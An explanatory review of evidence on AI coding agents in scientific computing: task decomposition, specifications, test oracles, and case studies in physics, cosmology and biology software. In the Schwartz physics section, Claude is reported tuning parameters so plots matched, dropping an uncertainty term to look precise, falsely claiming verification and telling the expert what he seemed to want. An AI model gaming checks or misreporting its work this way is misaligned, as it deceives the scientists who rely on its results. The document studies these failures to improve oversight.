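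A person can also test the program without reading its code by changing one of the stored matrices and recalculating the energy. If the energy stays the same whichever matrix they change, the program is not calculating it from the converted state.

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Quantum Simulation through Large Language Model Agents*, warn of a similar risk with famous results. One of their tasks was to find the magnetic field at which a two-dimensional magnet changes phase. The value for a very large magnet is well known, about 3.04 in the physical model's units, so a language model may report this value even if its simulation has failed. A match with a known answer is evidence only if the program could have produced a different one. A physicist who supervised a particle physics project also encountered faked agreement.

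### Unequal rules and a single supervisor

In the DMRG study, Zhou stopped most direct attempts after about 20 rounds but set no fixed limit for guided ones. This difference is very unlikely to explain the result, because every guided attempt succeeded within 13 rounds.

Zhou's way of counting rounds is a more serious problem, because it starts with the coding model's first program and leaves out the work of writing and revising the specification. Guided attempts therefore used model time that the table does not show. A fairer comparison would let the direct group use the same amount of computation for its own planning. Without that, the experiment cannot separate the benefit of a written specification from the benefit of more computation.

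The fermion study also used different pass criteria for direct and guided attempts. Direct attempts had to meet energy targets with a bond dimension of 64 and show that the error shrank quickly as the bond dimension grew. Guided attempts had to cover eight pairing strengths, with a bond dimension of 256 for the weaker ones, and satisfy the checks from the review. Programs that copied the exact energy or never reached 60 sites would have failed under either set. Zhou rejected other direct attempts because the norm or the signs were wrong. Those cases are harder to judge, since the targets listed for direct attempts concern only the energy.

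The guided fermion attempts combined a specification, a review, gates and a structured report. Any of these might have made the difference. Zhou proposes testing specifications alone, gates alone, both together and neither.

Zhou also supplied all the human feedback and co-wrote the article on the fermion conversion. Someone who helped develop a method knows which results to suspect and what to require of a program. The rules against reading code and supplying formulas limited this advantage but did not remove it. Another physicist might have missed the copied energies or accepted a program that worked only for small systems.

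Zhou published the transcripts, so others can check whether the comments stayed within the rules. In *Co-Authoring with AI* (2026), an essay about writing the paper with a language model, Zhou argues that journals should require complete transcripts like these.

The claim about speed has less support than the pass rates. Zhou reports that the DMRG work took about 14 hours of active collaboration within one day and contrasts this with three to six months of traditional development. Nobody timed a comparable physicist writing the program without a model. In the later version of the paper, Zhou calls the timeline illustrative and suggests comparing it with an experienced researcher's effort rather than a beginning student's.

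### Written guidance in other physics projects

Two related projects, which used different models and software, support the idea that written guidance helps. Li and colleagues gave agents a selection of tutorials, examples and code excerpts for a library that works with matrix product states and similar structures. Agents without the selection did less well, even though they could search the library's entire source code, which was nearly 20 times as long. Agents that had the selection and divided the work among specialized roles succeeded about 90 percent of the time.

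One agent without the selection left the bond dimension at 1 before simulating how a system changes over time. The output looked complete, but almost every point on the chart was unreliable. Others took energies in electronvolts from a paper without converting them to the units the library expected. A person familiar with the library could have written down these settings and conventions in advance.

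*QuantumMatterExplorer* (2026) found that written instructions for a DMRG library greatly reduced coding errors by an agent based on Gemma 4. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, could not produce a working calculation even with the instructions. This agrees with Zhou's finding that guidance cannot always compensate for a weak coding model.

Zhou played a limited part in dividing the problem, setting up the stages and the pass criteria while models extracted the theory and wrote the specifications. GPT 5.4 wrote DMRG specifications that led to working programs with all four coding models, even though it had failed every time it tried to program directly from the review. A model can therefore do some of the decomposition if asked to do it as a separate step. All groups received a physicist's feedback, but none worked from a specification written by a physicist, so the experiment does not show the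 separate effect of either.

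## Studies of people dividing the work into steps

In SciCode and in Zhou's guided attempts, the models had steps or a specification before they began coding. A person with a new task has to find the steps, or judge the ones a model proposes, while working. Two studies observed people doing this. In a controlled comparison of interfaces, people felt more in control when they worked in steps, but their results did not measurably improve. In a study of developers fixing real software, those who worked in steps succeeded about twice as often, but they had chosen that approach themselves.

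### Three interfaces for the same data analysis

For *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024) first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. Participants often had to infer the model's assumptions from its code, and 36 of their 301 messages corrected an assumption. The researchers then built three interfaces on GPT-4 Turbo that differed in when people could see and change the assumptions.

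In the conversational version, the model listed its assumptions and immediately wrote and ran code for the whole task. The person could not edit the list or the code, so they had to make every correction in a follow-up message.

The stepwise version presented one subgoal at a time, such as cleaning a column of data. The person could edit the assumptions for that subgoal before the model wrote the code, and edit the code afterwards. The model then proposed the next subgoal.

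The phasewise version covered the whole task in three phases: assumptions about each relevant column and the desired output, then a plan, then the code. The person could edit each phase before moving to the next. In both new versions, the model broke down the task and the person reviewed the breakdown.

The 18 participants all knew Python and analysed data regularly. Each did two tasks with each interface, in a balanced order, with 15 minutes per task. The researchers had chosen and altered the tasks so that the model failed all ten trial runs on every interface when nobody intervened.

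One task asked for the 20 most popular Korean dramas with only one genre. A correct program had to exclude dramas whose genre was listed as "Unknown" and deal with a few absurdly large vote counts. A program that skipped either step would still print a plausible list, so the task tested whether people noticed silent errors.

### Measured results and reported feelings

Each column of the table covers 36 attempts. The researcher gave a hint when a participant said they were finished but the result still contained an error.

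| | Conversational | Stepwise | Phasewise |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tasks not completed | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Hints needed | 13 | 8 | 10 |
| Average time for completed tasks | 543 s | 588 s | 658 s |

The differences in hints and time were not statistically significant, and too few tasks failed to compare failure rates meaningfully. With 18 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The raw results were also mixed, since people needed the fewest hints with the stepwise version but failed the most tasks with it.

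Participants completed 101 of the 108 tasks, which overstates how well they would have done alone. They said 31 times that a result was finished when it still had errors, and a scientist working without a researcher present would have kept those errors.

The results were much clearer for participants' perceptions. With both new versions, participants reported more control over the analysis and found it easier to check and correct the model's work. They did not feel more successful, and their ratings of how easily they could steer the model towards the desired solution did not differ significantly. They also felt more overwhelmed by information with the phasewise version than with the conversational one.

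Participants' comments suggest how steps could help. One participant questioned the assumptions more when they were editable and otherwise tended to accept them. Another found the "Unknown" genre in the phasewise version's summary of the column and corrected the assumption at once.

A third participant felt less need to check the result after inspecting every step. That confidence is justified only if the inspections are reliable, as the earlier calculation for a ten-step program showed.

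Unlike the conversational interface, the new ones also had editable code and a side panel for asking questions about the data, which every participant used. Even the stronger sense of control may therefore be due to these features as well as the steps.

### Developers working on their own projects

*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) studied a less artificial situation. The researchers watched 19 professional developers at one company use a coding agent on 33 open issues (bug reports and feature requests) in software projects the developers had already contributed to. Sessions lasted about an hour. The agent was Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a weak model by late 2026 standards.

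Developers abandoned four issues for outside reasons, such as doubts that the issue was valid. They solved 16 of the other 29, or 55 percent. An issue counted as solved if the developer was satisfied with the fix, including six cases that still needed tests or configuration after the session. No hidden tests confirmed these judgements.

Some developers gave the agent the whole issue description and asked for a solution. Others divided the issue into smaller tasks and moved to the next task only when they were satisfied with the current one. The table compares these strategies and several other things that developers did.

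| What the developer did | Solved when they did this | Solved when they did not |
|---|---:|---:|
| Worked in increments instead of handing over the whole issue | 83% | 38% |
| Supplied expert knowledge | 14 of 22 | 2 of 7 |
| Asked the agent to revise its code | 13 of 19 | 3 of 10 |
| Wrote some of the code by hand | 11 of 14 | 5 of 15 |
| Debugged or tested by hand | 10 of 19 | 6 of 10 |

The counts for revision follow from the published percentages. If each success belongs to one of the two strategies, the first row must represent 10 of 12 issues and 6 of 16 issues, because no other whole numbers fit both percentages and the total.

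Expert knowledge here means something the agent could not have learned from the issue or an error message. For example, one developer told the agent that the project does not usually set an upper limit on a version number. Developers supplied such knowledge in 49 percent of their requests for new code and 65 percent of their requests for revisions, which means that much of it came out only once they had something to react to.

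### Easier issues and better-informed developers

If the strategy made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between 10 of 12 and 6 of 16 would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. This calculation treats the issues as independent, although some developers worked on more than one. A more serious problem is that developers chose both their issues and their strategies, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

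Suppose that developers solve 90 percent of easy issues and 30 percent of hard ones, whichever strategy they use. If 10 of the 12 incremental issues were easy, the expected success rate would be

(10 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3) / 12 = 80%.

If only 3 of the 16 issues in the other group were easy, it would be

(3 × 0.9 + 13 × 0.3) / 16 = 41%.

These rates would produce nearly the observed gap even if working in steps had no benefit. This would require a very uneven mix of issues, but difficulty did vary a great deal. Developers solved all 5 bugs that affected only the user interface and 5 of the 13 others.

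Developers' knowledge of the project could also produce this pattern. Someone who knows a project well can see how an issue divides into parts, explain an unwritten convention and recognize a good fix. Developers with more than ten recent contributions supplied expert knowledge in 70 percent of their requests for code, compared with 48 percent for other developers. Those who worked in steps also supplied it more often than those who handed over the whole issue. The success rates for working in steps and for supplying expert knowledge are therefore partly based on the same people.

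The table could also understate the benefit of dividing issues into steps. One developer who had used Cursor before handed over self-contained issues whole and gave more direction on issues that involved several parts of the code. If others did the same, the issues they divided were the harder ones.

The rows on revision and handwritten code have another weakness, because progress can cause these behaviours as well as result from them. Developers have a reason to request one more change or type the last few lines when a fix nearly works, and they stop when they see no prospect of success. Researchers would have to assign the strategy at random to separate these explanations. Kazemitabaar and colleagues controlled who used which interface and found no measurable gain, but their tasks were short and the model proposed the steps.

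### Reviewing the plan before the code

Many practitioners are nevertheless convinced that early review is worth the effort. Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026), in *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents*, describe how the AI research team at Infobip, a cloud communications company, divides its projects into four phases:

| Phase | What happens | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
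| Research | The agent explores the problem and the existing code without changing anything, and a person checks its findings | A document of confirmed findings |
| Planning | The person and the agent discuss possible approaches | A record of the decisions, without the abandoned ideas |
| Task definition | They divide the plan into tasks, each small enough for one session | A goal, conditions for acceptance and a method of checking for each task |
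| Implementation | The agent starts each task in a fresh session, then writes and checks the code | Code and a log of what happened |

People do most of their work in the first two phases. The team argues that a mistake in the research carries over into the plan and then into the code, where it takes more work to fix. For example, if a plan gives temperatures in Celsius for a formula that needs kelvin, and six tasks use that formula, the correction before coding is one line. After coding, it may affect six functions, as well as tests that pass because the agent wrote them from the same plan.

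Kapetanovic and colleagues add that repeated corrections can leave the code bloated and fragile. If a task turns out to be poorly defined, the team redefines it instead of patching the program.

They also try not to settle on an approach too soon. During research, the person guides the work but withholds their own opinions so as not to steer the agent towards an answer they favour. The team also avoids coding agents' planning modes, which in its experience produce a finished plan before anyone understands the problem well enough.

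Interviews in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) support part of this account. Developers put effort into plans so that they would have less to review and repair later, and several reported that vague plans led agents to misread the goal or overlook constraints.

The Infobip report gives no success rates or comparison with projects run differently. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners have no established way to measure whether such a workflow works better than giving the model the task without one. Their argument that early mistakes spread is plausible, and the term missing from the tritium program is an example. But people may not catch most of these mistakes by reading a plan, since an omission is as easy to overlook in a plan as in a program.

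### What dividing the work costs

The first drawback of working in steps is the time it takes. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, developers who worked in increments sent an average of 11 messages per issue, compared with 7 for those who handed over the whole issue. They were also more likely to read the existing code themselves. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 38 percent of developers reported working without an agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task. Someone also has to read the plan, which takes considerable work when it has 102 tasks, as it did in one physics project.

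For small tasks, the extra work may not make the program more correct. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) compared plain requests with detailed agreements covering the task, the agent's authority and the conditions for accepting its work. Over 64 runs, the agreements made the results easier to review but not more often correct, because the models could already do such small, well-specified tasks.

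Dividing a problem into steps can also lock in a wrong approach. If the physicist's plan in the oscillator example had begun with "write a function for the explicit Euler method", the agent could have completed every step correctly and still produced the faulty program. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes the same weakness in agents that follow a list of steps. These agents usually commit to one division of the problem and explore little beyond it if the plan is wrong.

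In the study of data analysis interfaces, participants using the stepwise version could not see what came next, so they had to approve each step before they knew its consequences. If they later changed an early step, the program regenerated all the steps after it and discarded their edits to those steps, so some participants avoided useful corrections. Many wanted to see a result first and then improve it, and Kazemitabaar and colleagues suggest that such tools should attempt the whole task once before offering detailed control.

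In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) measured how different plans affect coding agents. In 21,120 runs, agents based on four models tried to fix reported bugs. The standard plan had four steps: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code and check the change. Every model fixed fewer bugs without this plan, but the drop was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which tended to follow similar steps anyway.

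A plan missing one step could be worse than no plan. When the plan omitted only the step of writing reproduction tests, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small wrote those tests less consistently than they did without a plan, and their success fell notably. The incomplete plan apparently discouraged useful work that the models would otherwise have done. The evidence from DeepSeek-R1 is less informative because, in 349 runs with this plan, it wrote commands in a format that the software could not execute.

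Even the good plan sometimes kept an agent from fixing a bug that it fixed without the plan. Liu and colleagues found 31 such cases across the four models, after excluding tasks whose results varied between repeated runs. In the cases they examined, the agents following the plan had written a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing the program to pass it. Without the plan, the same model had skipped the test and written a correct fix. The models may have memorized some of those fixes, since the bugs were public and could have been in the training data.

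### Whether stronger agents still gain from human-made steps

Models that plan better should need less help with planning. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, tested this with step lists that the agent wrote and updated itself. On a benchmark of 500 software issues, the list raised the success rate of the smallest model, with 30 billion parameters, from 13.6 to 25.2 percent. The success rates of the two strongest models fell by 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points with the list, but the models cost about 30 percent less to run. Much of the saving came from doing fewer checks after changing the code, which would be risky in a program prone to silent errors.

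A weaker model can benefit more from a stronger model's plan than from its own. In *DCAS* (2026), a model with 30 billion parameters solved 42.8 percent of its tasks without a planning step, 48.2 percent with its own plan and 57.8 percent with a plan from a stronger model. None of these plans came from a person, so the two studies do not show whether a specialist could improve on a strong agent's plan.

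The best evidence on that question concerns written procedures. In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents packages of instructions for handling a type of problem, sometimes with scripts and worked examples. Contributors took the packages from public collections or drew on their own experience, and could not include the answer to the specific task. Across 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software, the packages raised the average success rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent.

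GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, still gained 16 or 20 percentage points, depending on the agent software. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the weakest, gained only 4, which fits Zhou's finding that some models cannot use good guidance. The average gain was 29 points in natural science and 12 in software engineering. Li and colleagues attribute such differences to how much of the specialist procedure was already in the models' training data.

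These gains are probably larger than a user should expect on an arbitrary task. Reviewers removed candidate tasks on which the packages made no measurable difference, so the benchmark over-represents problems where written guidance matters. The procedures also describe a whole class of problems, so the gains show that a strong agent can still lack specialist know-how, but not that it needs a person to divide each new problem.

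Agents could not write useful packages for themselves. In three combinations, including one with GPT-5.5, success was 8 to 12 points lower than without a package. Sometimes the agent never opened the instructions it had written, and sometimes it had confidently written instructions that were wrong. The models in Zhou's study wrote useful specifications, but they could extract the method from a scientific paper.

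Human guidance can also make results worse. *SoK* (2026), a review that covers an earlier version of the same benchmark, reports that 16 of 84 tasks went worse with the packages. The largest drop, 39 points, was on a kind of task that the model already did well, where the instructions conflicted with its approach. *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that detailed checklists did not reliably beat general principles. An expert working with a strong agent may therefore do better to state the unusual conventions and the required checks, and leave routine steps to the agent.

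A test may be more useful than another step. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) gave agents different pieces of correct information about the same software issues. A test that reproduced the problem raised success more than any other piece, including the location of the code that needed changing. Such a test specifies precisely what the program must do. However, the researchers took this information from issues with known solutions, and new research has no known solutions to draw on.

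Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, compared instructions from people with instructions from AI systems. In 20 experiments with 737 participants, people gave more effective high-level instructions, while AI-written ones often made the results much worse. Groups did best when people gave the instructions and an AI system evaluated the results, which works only if the system can recognize a good result.

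## Scientists' own accounts of supervised projects

On 23 March 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two accounts of scientists using its coding agent. The physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised a calculation in a field he knows well, but nobody had completed it before, so he had no known answer to compare with. Siddharth Mishra-Sharma had an agent write a program for cosmology, an unfamiliar field, and relied on an established program to check it. In July, OpenAI published a report on eight scientific software projects. None of these projects had a comparison group, but the accounts follow individual errors through weeks of work, which benchmarks rarely do.

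### A calculation with no finished answer

In Anthropic's *Vibe physics* (2026), Schwartz, a professor at Harvard, describes spending two weeks in December 2025 testing whether he could guide Claude Opus 4.5 through a publishable calculation using only text instructions. He did not edit any files or paste in his own calculations, but he allowed himself to pass on text from GPT and Gemini.

The calculation concerns collisions between electrons and positrons, which send out sprays of other particles. Physicists describe the shape of a spray with a number called the C-parameter. They work out how the momentum divides among three perpendicular directions and combine the three shares, which add up to 1:

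C = 3(λ₁λ₂ + λ₂λ₃ + λ₃λ₁)

Two particles flying apart along one line give C = 0, and an even spread in all directions gives C = 1. Three particles always lie in one plane because their momenta have to cancel, so one share is zero and C cannot exceed 3/4. Higher values require at least four particles.

The simplest approximation allows for only three particles, so its predicted rate drops abruptly to zero at C = 3/4. The next approximation gives a rate that grows without limit just above that point. Physicists call this a Sudakov shoulder. They correct the prediction by resummation, which adds up the largest terms from all the higher approximations.

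Schwartz chose the problem because he was confident he could solve it himself. He compares it to a graduate student's first project, in which the supervisor can check every step. He also had partial reference results, including an older paper's coefficient for the largest terms and a simulation program called EVENT2, but no one had yet produced the complete curve.

### A convincing draft after three days

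Schwartz first asked the leading models to write the whole paper from a single request, and they all failed. He then had Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 each propose a plan and merge the best ideas. Claude divided the merged plan into 102 tasks in seven stages. It worked through them in order and wrote a summary file for each so it could look up earlier results.

The task list made omissions easy to notice. After finishing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage, Claude reported that it was ready for the second, and Schwartz pointed out that half were missing. The list helped less with a task that Claude had completed incorrectly.

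By the end of the third day, Claude had completed 65 tasks and written a 20-page draft. After some trouble with factors of 2 and with grouping the data, its theoretical curve agreed with the EVENT2 simulation. The draft looked professional, but Schwartz read it closely and found that some formulas did not match Claude's notes and that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots agree instead of finding the underlying errors.

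The clearest case involved an uncertainty band, the shaded region that shows how far a prediction might be off. Schwartz had asked for the standard method, which repeats the calculation with different energy scales for the initial collision, the jets of particles and the low-energy radiation. Claude judged the variation from the initial collision too large and left it out, then smoothed the curve to make it look better.

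Suppose the three variations are 6, 3 and 2 percent and the physicist combines them by adding their squares. The total uncertainty is

√(6² + 3² + 2²) = 7 percent.

Without the largest variation, it falls to 3.6 percent. The faulty plot then looks more precise than the correct one, so a reader judging by appearance would prefer the faulty one. Schwartz concluded that he would have to check every step himself.

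### Two sentences that took hours to write

The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the prediction into separate factors for the initial collision, each jet and the low-energy radiation. All the later results depended on this formula, which Claude had copied from a different physical system without adapting it. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz did not notice the mistake at first.

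Schwartz spent hours confirming that Claude's treatment of the jets was wrong. He then told Claude this in a two-sentence comment, which also said that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles. Claude corrected the formula and recalculated what depended on it.

The finished paper, Schwartz's *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), explains why this calculation needs its own jet function. The usual jet function measures a jet's total mass, but near the shoulder the calculation depends on how far the jet's particles move out of the plane of the collision.

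The number or length of an expert's messages is a poor measure of their contribution. Anthropic reports 51,248 messages and 50 to 60 hours of human oversight for the project. That is about 15 messages per minute of oversight, so most must have been automatic exchanges between the agent and its tools.

The draft also asserted, without a derivation, that low-energy radiation raises C in proportion to its energy. The definition of C is enough to show that this cannot be right in general. If the extra particle stays in the plane of the other three, one of the three shares is still zero and C cannot rise above 3/4. If a particle with 1 percent of the energy leaves at right angles to the plane, the shares become about 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, which gives

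C = 3(0.495² + 2 × 0.495 × 0.01) ≈ 0.765.

When Schwartz told Claude to redo this part from scratch, Claude found that the effect depends on the square of the momentum out of the plane, so the direction matters as much as the energy.

### Cross-checks that Claude knew but did not use

Claude could not identify which checks to apply to its results, so Schwartz named them one by one. The checks were standard in his field, and each revealed errors in the equations or the code.

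One was the fixed-order limit. A resummed formula contains terms from every level of approximation, so its first terms have to match an ordinary calculation. For example, if L is a large logarithm, a formula such as e^(−aL²) expands to

1 − aL² + a²L⁴/2 − …

The coefficient a must match the value physicists have already calculated in the ordinary way. Near the C-parameter shoulder, each of the two quark jets contributes 4/3 to the corresponding coefficient and the gluon jet contributes 3, for a total of 17/3. A different number would point to an error in the resummation.

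Another check, renormalization group invariance, required no reference result. The separate factors contain an arbitrary energy scale μ, which has to cancel when the program multiplies them. In a simplified case, the factors (Q/μ)ᵃ and (μ/q)ᵃ combine to give (Q/q)ᵃ, and μ disappears. If an error changes one of the exponents, the prediction depends on a number the physicist can choose freely.

Once Schwartz mentioned these checks, Claude carried out each in about five minutes without needing an explanation. Schwartz estimates that a student unfamiliar with a check might need two weeks. The model was therefore able to do the checks, but did not do them until an expert briefly prompted it.

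General requests to verify its work were much less effective with Claude. It sometimes reported that it had verified a result when it had not. One of its verification documents contained coefficients that did not appear in the paper. Claude also tended to stop after finding one error, so Schwartz repeated the request until it found nothing new.

Schwartz also reported that if he pushed Claude to think hard about something, it would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not that answer was justified. Experts with no reference result are especially vulnerable to this, because they are least likely to question the answer they expect.

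### Models that check one another

Schwartz had Claude write out every calculation in detail and passed the results to GPT and Gemini before checking them himself. The models caught some of one another's errors. GPT also solved the hardest integral, which concerned the low-energy radiation, and Claude used the solution in the paper.

Schwartz treated agreement among all three models as a good sign, but in a few cases they had all missed the same terms. None of them correctly applied the MS-bar scheme, a standard convention for removing infinite quantities and certain constants from a calculation, and they could not sort out a leftover ln(4π). He found these mistakes by going through the work himself.

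Suppose each of three models overlooks 20 percent of errors. If they do so independently, all three miss an error only 0.2³ = 0.8 percent of the time. If they overlook the same errors because they share a knowledge gap, that rate can reach 20 percent, the same as with one model. Models trained on much the same textbooks and papers probably fall somewhere in between.

A more favourable example is MHCflurry, software that predicts which protein fragments the immune system's T cells are likely to encounter. Its developers describe moving it to a newer machine learning library in OpenAI's field report, *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues (2026). Small numerical differences remained after long work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so the developers added OpenAI's Codex. One agent wrote code and the other reviewed it, and they swapped roles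 when progress stalled.

The developers report that the two agents found different errors. However, reviews alone did not always settle the differences, and some led to unnecessary code with new bugs. The old version of MHCflurry still worked, which gave the developers a better check than either agent could provide. They compared the old and new versions on 315 combinations of protein fragments and immune gene variants and required close agreement on every predicted quantity.

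Neither Schwartz nor the MHCflurry developers tested how much of the benefit came from using two different models. A second session of Claude Code might also have found some of the errors, because it would have started without the first session's history.

### A cosmology program with CLASS as its test oracle

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a cosmology program over several days with occasional supervision. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at Anthropic, had only a general familiarity with the relevant cosmology and could not have written the program alone in a reasonable time.

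The program, a Boltzmann solver, calculates how light, ordinary matter, neutrinos and dark matter evolved in the early universe. From this it predicts the pattern of faint variations in the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the Big Bang. Cosmologists compare these predictions with telescope data to estimate, for example, how much dark matter there is. The new version also had to calculate how its output changes when an input changes, which makes these estimates much faster to compute.

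Cosmologists already had two trusted solvers, CLASS and CAMB. Mishra-Sharma told the agent to reproduce the features of CLASS and to keep running unit tests, with CLASS as the reference for correct results.

The target was agreement within 0.1 percent for the main scientific outputs, because CLASS and CAMB typically agree at about that level. Two groups of specialists wrote those programs, so the difference between them gives a rough idea of how far apart two good solvers can be. A much looser target could have let real errors through, while a much stricter one could have made the agent reproduce numerical details of CLASS that have no physical meaning.

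The agent logged its progress, including failed approaches, so that later sessions would not repeat them. Mishra-Sharma also recommends a loop that asks the agent, whenever it claims to be done, whether it has really finished. The example request limits the loop to 20 repetitions and requires 0.1 percent accuracy across the whole range of inputs.

The program's various outputs agreed with CLASS to within 1 percent, which is looser than the target. The match was not acceptable in every situation, and Mishra-Sharma does not consider the program ready for production use. Claude also made the published chart of the program's accuracy over time, reconstructing the history afterwards.

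Specialists have written comparable programs. Zhou, Giovanetti and Liu (2026) report agreement with CLASS within 1 percent for their solver ABCMB, and *SymBoltz.jl* (2025) reports agreement within 0.1 percent for another solver. These figures cannot be used to rank the three programs, because agreement depends on which inputs and outputs the developers compared. *SymBoltz.jl* also warns that new solvers need more work to reach the maturity of CLASS and CAMB.

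### What a reference program can replace

The two Anthropic projects divided the work differently:

| Part of the work | Schwartz's calculation | Mishra-Sharma's solver |
|---|---|---|
| Defining a correct result | Known limits, partial results and Schwartz's judgement | Agreement with CLASS |
| Noticing an error | Schwartz, sometimes after other models had checked | Mostly automatic comparison with CLASS |
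| Finding its cause | Often Schwartz, in the most serious case after hours of work | Mostly the agent, sometimes after hours of work |
| Judging whether the result was good enough | Schwartz | Mishra-Sharma, using the 0.1 percent target |

CLASS could partly replace the expert because the agent could read its source code and compare intermediate values as well as final results. A Boltzmann solver calculates in stages, and an error in an early stage affects everything after it. If there are 16 stages and the final results differ, comparing the values after the eighth stage shows which half contains the first discrepancy. Three more comparisons narrow it to one stage.

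This may explain why the oracle was so useful here, although giving models the correct final number made no significant difference in the study of quantum programs.

The agent still spent hours on bugs that, according to Mishra-Sharma, a cosmologist would have spotted instantly. Some involved gauge conventions, which are choices of coordinates for describing small irregularities in the universe. The equations look different in each gauge, so combining terms from different gauges produces an error even if each term is correct in its own gauge. The agent had to find these errors by working backwards from the disagreement with CLASS.

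Specialist knowledge therefore remained essential, but much of it was already in CLASS. This arrangement works for rewriting or speeding up an existing method. Schwartz could not have used it, because no program calculated the curve he wanted.

### Why agreement at one setting proves little

For part of the project, the agent tested its solver with only one set of inputs, which Mishra-Sharma says drastically reduced the chance of catching bugs.

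The rate at which the universe expands depends on its matter, its curvature and its dark energy. Ignoring radiation, the square of the rate, relative to today's, is

E² = Ωₘ(1 + z)³ + Ωₖ(1 + z)² + Ω_Λ,

where the three Ω values give the contributions of matter, curvature and dark energy, and z indicates how far back in time the calculation goes. Suppose a program has a minus sign in front of the curvature term. If the only test uses a flat universe, Ωₖ is zero and the program agrees perfectly with CLASS.

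Now suppose the values are 0.30 for matter, 0.05 for curvature and 0.65 for dark energy. At z = 1, the correct result is

E² = 2.40 + 0.20 + 0.65 = 3.25,

while the faulty program returns 2.85. Its expansion rate is 6.4 percent too low, or 64 times the permitted error. Testing the flat universe more precisely would never reveal this.

An agent that keeps revising its code can also make two errors cancel at the setting it tests. Claude did something similar when it adjusted parameters to make Schwartz's plots agree, although an agent can make errors cancel without intending to. The errors usually stop cancelling when someone changes the inputs.

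Testing every combination is rarely practical. The standard cosmological model has six main parameters, and trying three values for each would give 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Changing one parameter at a time requires only 13 runs, including the starting point, but can miss errors that appear when two parameters change together. A cosmologist can choose combinations that make particular terms large, such as those describing a strongly curved universe. Someone without that knowledge can at least have the program draw settings at random from the whole range.

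### A genome aligner that stalled at 90 percent

OpenAI's field report describes other scientists who used existing programs as test oracles, mostly for biology software. One project aimed to speed up a program that simulates DNA sequencing, and its output had to stay byte-for-byte identical. The agent needed almost no supervision because any change in the output counted as an error. The other seven projects required more human judgement, and deciding what to compare was a large part of the work.

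James Ferguson and colleagues used Claude Code to rewrite STAR, a program that finds where short pieces of RNA sequence, called reads, belong in a genome. Many laboratories depend on STAR, but it no longer appears to be actively maintained. The original has more than 20,000 lines of code, and the researchers wanted a version that was easier to maintain. They compared five properties of each alignment, including its position and a score for how reliable that position is.

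Progress stalled at about 90 percent agreement. Several bugs overlapped, so correcting one lowered the overall score, and the agent then undid the correction. The researchers got past this by letting the agent add printed output to STAR itself, so that it could follow a single read through both programs and find where they diverged. They also told it to keep a justified correction even when the score fell for a while.

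One type of bug was using "greater than or equal to" where STAR uses "greater than". The two conditions differ only when the values are equal, so most reads came out the same. Tracing individual reads could expose such a difference, but the overall percentage didn't indicate the cause.

On 10,000 yeast reads, the new program eventually agreed with STAR on 99.8 percent of single reads and 99.9 percent of paired ones, after the researchers excluded cases in which STAR chooses at random. Trials in a complete analysis pipeline then revealed further errors. The program counted some unmapped reads in the wrong category and left out information that a later program needed to estimate gene activity.

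It also added 33 to the quality scores of the sequence data. Some file formats add 33 to store each score as a text character, but this format stores the number itself. The mistake doubled the reported average quality. None of these errors affected the five properties in the comparison, so even 100 percent agreement would not have ruled them out. The researchers found them by using the output as other scientists would.

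### Statistical software that looked right

Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho had GPT-5.2 rewrite bayesm, a statistics package that researchers use to study consumers' choices. Its methods rely on random sampling, so two correct programs do not give identical numbers. Bai and Ho therefore required average results to differ by no more than a quarter of the statistical uncertainty. The rewrite met this standard and ran at least 2.3 times as fast on their main test. A person spent less than five hours guiding the model.

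They then had agents add two extensions, and both initially contained silent errors. Some of the early checks had given good results:

| Error | Check that gave a good result | Check that exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted scales for the sampler's steps | Average results on models with similarly uncertain parameters | A model with very unequal uncertainties |
| Faulty construction of the sampler's path | Average results | Simulated data with known answers |
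| One fixed constant in place of an adaptive rule | Correlation of 0.991 with the original program | Comparison of individual coefficients |

The first error involved a sampler that explores possible parameter values. It should take large steps for uncertain parameters and small steps for well-known ones. The step scale should be proportional to the variance, a measure of uncertainty, but the program used 1 divided by the variance. If two parameters both have a variance of 4, both scales are wrong by the same factor, and the program compensates when it automatically adjusts the overall step size. If the variances are 9 and 1, the scales should be in the ratio 9 to 1, but the program sets them at 1 to 9.

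The early tests happened to use parameters with similar variances, so the error had no visible effect, as in the cosmology tests at a single setting. Though present from the start, it became apparent only when the sampler failed on a different statistical model.

The correlation of 0.991 was also misleading. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, and a constant shift or a change of scale does not affect it. For example, the values 1, 2 and 3 correlate perfectly with 3, 5 and 7. Bai and Ho found that 11 of the 14 coefficients in the extension differed from the original by more than their limit.

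The agent had used one fixed number in place of a rule that adapts to each coefficient. In the original, a summary measure of the variation the model explained was 0.214. Different values of the fixed number gave 0.152 and 0.272, so an agent whose only target was 0.214 could probably have reached it by choosing a value in between, without restoring the missing rule.

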